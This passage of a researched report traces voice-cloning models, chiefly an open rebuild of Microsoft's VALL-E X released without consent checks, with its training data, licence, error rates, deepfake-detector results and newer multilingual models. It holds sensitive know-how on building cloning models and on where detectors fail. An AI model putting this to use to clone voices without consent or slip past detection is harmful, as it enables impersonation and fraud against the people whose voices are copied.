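| Personal Voice, from 2023 | Approved customers | Recorded consent, limits on use, watermarks | Protecting people's rights and countering deepfakes |
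| VibeVoice, 2025 | Anyone, until Microsoft removed the TTS code | Removal of the code after misuse | Use inconsistent with the intended purpose |

The release of VibeVoice shows that in 2025 Microsoft had no fixed rule against publishing models that can clone voices. Its removal shows that misuse could change the company's mind, but copies that others had already made stayed online. Microsoft could still suspend a Personal Voice customer, but it couldn't cut off someone who had already downloaded VibeVoice.

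## Who rebuilt VALL-E X, and what did they make available?

A developer known as Plachtaa released a working rebuild of VALL-E X on 14 August 2023, 160 days after Microsoft's paper. It could clone voices in English, Chinese and Japanese, and anyone could download it. But it learned from about a fortieth as much speech as Microsoft's model, and in an independent test it made more word errors than the four other cloning models tested.

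### From code to a working model

Plachtaa built on earlier attempts to copy VALL-E, the English-only model. Three projects mattered most.

| Developer | Dates in 2023 | Code | Training recipe | Usable checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| enhuiz | 11 January | Yes | Basic commands | No |
| lifeiteng | 27 January; version 1.0 on 14 April | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plachtaa | 29 July; checkpoint on 14 August | Only for running the model | No | Yes |

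The first project appeared six days after the VALL-E paper. In a copy of the project's description kept by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, enhuiz warns that the only worked example has memorised a single recording and is "not usable". A trained model was "yet to come", and was still missing when the index last updated its copy in October 2024.

The second developer, lifeiteng, got further. *VALL-E 1.0 Release notes* (2023) lists training commands, sample audio and support for Mandarin. English training used LibriTTS, a public collection of audiobook speech, and ran on a single GPU with 24 GB of memory, whereas Microsoft had used 16 GPUs for VALL-E. But lifeiteng chose not to share a trained model. The project page, as Ecosyste.ms records it, repeats Microsoft's warning about impersonation and adds: "To avoid abuse, Well-trained models and services will not be provided."

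Plachtaa then used lifeiteng's training code to train a model and released the weights. Plachtaa published no training code, saying it would be the same as lifeiteng's. Withholding the weights had therefore not prevented a public model, because the training code was enough for someone else to train one.

Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft had also made the work easier by describing VALL-E X in enough detail to copy, including its equations, network sizes and training set-up. Meta had published the codec, EnCodec, so developers only had to train the two Transformers that predict its codes. They could get training data from public speech collections. They mainly lacked Microsoft's trained weights and computing resources.

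### What Plachtaa released

Songting's *Model Card* (2023) describes the rebuild as two Transformers of 150 million parameters each, with the same roles as in Microsoft's model. The checkpoint is a single 1.48 GB file, which Plachta offers on the model-sharing site Hugging Face (*VALL-E-X*). The model runs on a consumer graphics card with 6 GB of memory, or more slowly on an ordinary processor.

The model needs a prompt of 3 to 10 seconds. The prompt and the new speech together should last less than 22 seconds, because Plachtaa trained it only on clips shorter than that. A later update handles longer texts by splitting them into sentences. The rebuild keeps the language ID, so users can choose the accent. It has no built-in translation, so *Demo of reproduced VALL-E X* suggests using Google Translate.

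Plachtaa chose the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell software with few conditions. That may not have allowed commercial use of the whole system, because the rebuild depends on EnCodec's codes. In the first VALL-E project, enhuiz had warned that EnCodec carried a non-commercial licence.

The demo page lists 704 hours of English training data, 598 of Chinese and 437 of Japanese, for a total of 1,739 hours. Microsoft used roughly 85 times as much English and about 17 times as much Chinese. The model card doesn't describe the training data.

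Some of the data came from public collections such as LibriTTS and AISHELL. The demo page describes the rest as "self-gathered" and does not identify the speakers. Ecosyste.ms' *Plachtaa/VALL-E-X issues and pull requests* lists users' questions about the training datasets and their copyright. The developers closed the copyright question but left one about the datasets open.

### Consent and misuse

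Plachtaa did not require the speaker's approval, which Microsoft had named as a condition for real-world use. According to the project's README, its introductory page, users can make a voice prompt "with any person, character or even your own voice". In the README's example, the cloned voice of a video-game character says "This machine has taken my voice".

Plachtaa also put the model online for people who didn't want to install it. Users of the page, *VALL-E X*, provide a recording and a text, but the instructions include no step for confirming that the speaker agrees. In the model card's "Broader Implications" section, Songting mentions accessibility tools and virtual assistants but no risks.

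By October 2024, 7,625 people had bookmarked the project on GitHub and users had made 758 copies of the repository, according to Ecosyste.ms. These figures don't measure how many people used it to clone a voice, or whose voices they cloned.

No documented case of fraud, harassment or impersonation appears to name Plachtaa's model. This is only weak evidence that people used it harmlessly, because listeners can seldom tell which tool produced a fake recording, and the README mentions no watermark that would help. Would-be abusers also had other tools, such as ElevenLabs's.

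### How close did the rebuild come?

Plachtaa's demo page plays the output of the rebuild and of Microsoft's models side by side but gives no scores.

*Cross-Domain Audio Deepfake Detection* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives some independent figures for Plachtaa's model. The Huawei team used it and four others to generate English speech from English prompts. Plachtaa's model had a word error rate of 10.1%, the highest of the five, compared with 2.4% for real recordings. Its speaker similarity, 0.56, tied for the best.

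The test also included YourTTS, which allows a rough comparison with Microsoft's results. VALL-E X had made fewer word errors than YourTTS and matched the speaker's voice more closely, and Wang and colleagues had found the same for VALL-E with English prompts and output. Plachtaa's model scored slightly higher than YourTTS on voice similarity, 0.56 to 0.53, but made nearly twice as many word errors, 10.1% to 5.4%. The tests used different sentences and tools, but the results suggest that Plachtaa reproduced VALL-E X's voice similarity better than its clarity.

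The model was also unreliable. Li and colleagues rejected a clip if a speech recogniser got more than 10% of its characters wrong, and retried up to five times with other recordings. When the prompts came from TED talks, Plachtaa's model produced 452 usable clips for 899 sentences, while each of the other four models produced at least 816. The team blames the relative instability of the VALL-E design, which fits Microsoft's finding that VALL-E sometimes dropped or repeated words. Users of the rebuild also reported repeated words, as well as robotic and muffled voices, though we can't tell from their reports how common these faults were.

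These figures cover only English. No independent test seems to have measured how well the rebuild uses a person's voice to speak a language they don't know, which was the purpose of VALL-E X.

The figures are also easy to misread, because Li and colleagues call Plachtaa's model "VALL-E". The link to Plachtaa's project is in an appendix. A reader who misses the link could mistake 10.1% for the error rate of Microsoft's model.

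### Would more data have closed the gap?

Results from a larger rebuild suggest that more data would have helped. *Amphion* (2023) describes an open-source toolkit for generating speech and music that includes a version of VALL-E trained on 45,000 hours of speech. This version matched the speaker similarity Microsoft had reported for VALL-E (0.51) and had a lower word error rate (3.4%, compared with Microsoft's 3.8%).

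The match is less exact than it looks because Amphion's developers tested recordings of 10 to 20 seconds, while Microsoft's were 4 to 10 seconds long. In both tests, the model continued a recording after its first 3 seconds, and those seconds of real speech helped to keep the error rate down. They made up a larger share of Microsoft's shorter recordings, so they should have helped more in Microsoft's test. The result is still good evidence that outsiders could come close to VALL-E when they had enough data, but it doesn't show that they could do the same for VALL-E X.

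Bozik, Verberne and Borekens (2024), in *VALL-E Revisited*, instead tried to manage with very little data. They rebuilt VALL-E from Microsoft's description, made the second network smaller, and trained the model on 221 hours of clean speech in two languages, less than 1% of what Microsoft used for VALL-E. They report "high-quality" speech and offer samples, but they give no listener ratings, word error rates or similarity scores, so the paper can't establish how much quality they lost.

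The study is more informative about what makes VALL-E hard to copy. Bozik and colleagues had to use the same mask when generating speech as in training, or the output was unintelligible. A mask is a rule that controls which parts of a sequence the network can use when it makes a prediction. The second network also became unstable when they trained it with less precise numbers to save computation, so they had to adjust its size and settings.

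They also found it hard to tell whether training was working. The share of codes the model predicted correctly kept rising, but a second measure, which allowed for correct codes arriving slightly late, followed a different pattern. Even a trained model needed careful tuning. When the team made the choice of codes less random, the voice slowed down and paused often.

Because of such choices, a rebuild can follow the paper and still differ from the original. For example, lifeiteng offered several ways to give the second network a sample of the speaker's voice during training. lifeiteng recommended taking the sample from the start of the same clip, whereas Microsoft had used a neighbouring sentence.

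### Can software detect the speech?

Researchers who build deepfake detectors used both Microsoft's samples and the rebuilds. They usually report an equal error rate. A detector gives each clip a score, and the equal error rate is its error rate when the cut-off is set so that it wrongly flags real speech as often as it misses fakes. Guessing would give about 50%.

In *CodecFake*, Wu, Tseng and Lee (2024) tested detectors on 36 VALL-E X samples from Microsoft's demonstration page. Two detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection of older synthetic speech, had error rates of 33% and 36%. They then ran real recordings through 15 codec models, labelled the output as fake, and trained a new detector on each model's output. The one trained on EnCodec's output did best, with an error rate of 5.56%.

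*CodecFake+* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, explains that this works because a decoder can leave similar traces whether its codes come from a real recording or from a model. The method should therefore work less well if someone changes the decoder. On 30 August 2023, Plachtaa replaced EnCodec's decoder with one called Vocos to improve the sound, so the 5.56% may not apply to the rebuild.

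The figure is also imprecise. With 36 samples, one mistake shifts the rate by almost 3 percentage points. The 5.56% was also the best result from 15 detectors. Wu and colleagues' headline result, an error rate of 0.4% for "VALL-E", comes from a larger test of 755 clips. But those clips were generated by one of Amphion's rebuilds, not Microsoft's model, and they copied only two speakers.

Plachtaa's model supplied 15,869 training clips, or 41 hours of speech, for the dataset that Li and colleagues built. Its speech was easy to detect as fake in clean audio. A detector trained only on YourTTS fakes had an error rate of 0.14% on the model's speech when the prompts came from audiobooks, and 0.61% when they came from TED talks. The same detector had error rates of 30% and 44% on speech from Seamless Expressive, a Meta model.

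Li and colleagues trained another detector on all five models in the dataset. Its error rate was 0.1% on clean audiobook speech but rose to 7.4% when they compressed the clips with EnCodec. Adding compressed and otherwise altered clips to the training data lowered the rate to 0.9%.

Newer training data helps too. *SpeechFake* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on the Huawei dataset. One detector's error rate was 8.55% after training on ASVspoof 2019, but 2.42% after training on SpeechFake's own much larger collection of recent fakes. The detector may cope less well with unfamiliar tools than this result suggests, because the new collection included speech from OpenVoice, one of the five models in the Huawei dataset.

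Detectors still have trouble with codec-based speech in general. In *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026), training on a new dataset cut two detectors' error rates on such speech from 31% and 33% to 10% and 11%, but the retrained detectors did no better than guessing on ASVspoof 5, a more recent standard collection. Detectors that rely on codec traces may also mistake a real voice for a fake if a phone or internet service transmits the call with a neural codec.

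### Open models in 2026

Open models now cover far more languages than Plachtaa's three. X-Voice, which Xu and colleagues released in May 2026, covers 30. It has 400 million parameters, only a third more than Plachtaa's two networks combined, but it was trained on 420,000 hours of speech. That is about 240 times as much as Plachtaa used and six times as much as Microsoft used for VALL-E X. Xu and colleagues published the training data as well as the model.

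Several other current models work much like VALL-E X. Xu and colleagues place Qwen3-TTS, MOSS-TTS and the Fish-Speech series in the same family because these models predict acoustic tokens one after another. The researchers argue that this approach is slow and lets early mistakes build up. X-Voice instead starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a complete mel spectrogram, the format that VALL-E had replaced with codes.

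X-Voice also works without a transcript of the speaker's recording, which VALL-E X required. This is useful for languages with few transcription tools and for dialects that people don't write down. Xu and colleagues first trained a version that did need transcripts and used it to generate about 10,500 hours of speech in the voices of real recordings. They then trained the final version to reproduce each real recording from a synthetic clip in the same voice, with the clip's transcript hidden so that the model had to learn the voice from the sound alone.

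To limit foreign accents, X-Voice separately controls how closely it follows the speaker's recording and how closely it follows the text and language. The recording has full influence from the first step, to fix the voice early, while the influence of the text and language builds up from zero. A user can therefore strengthen the pronunciation of the new language without weakening the voice to the same degree. In their own tests, Xu and colleagues found that X-Voice was comparable to Qwen3-TTS, a much larger model, at cloning voices across languages.
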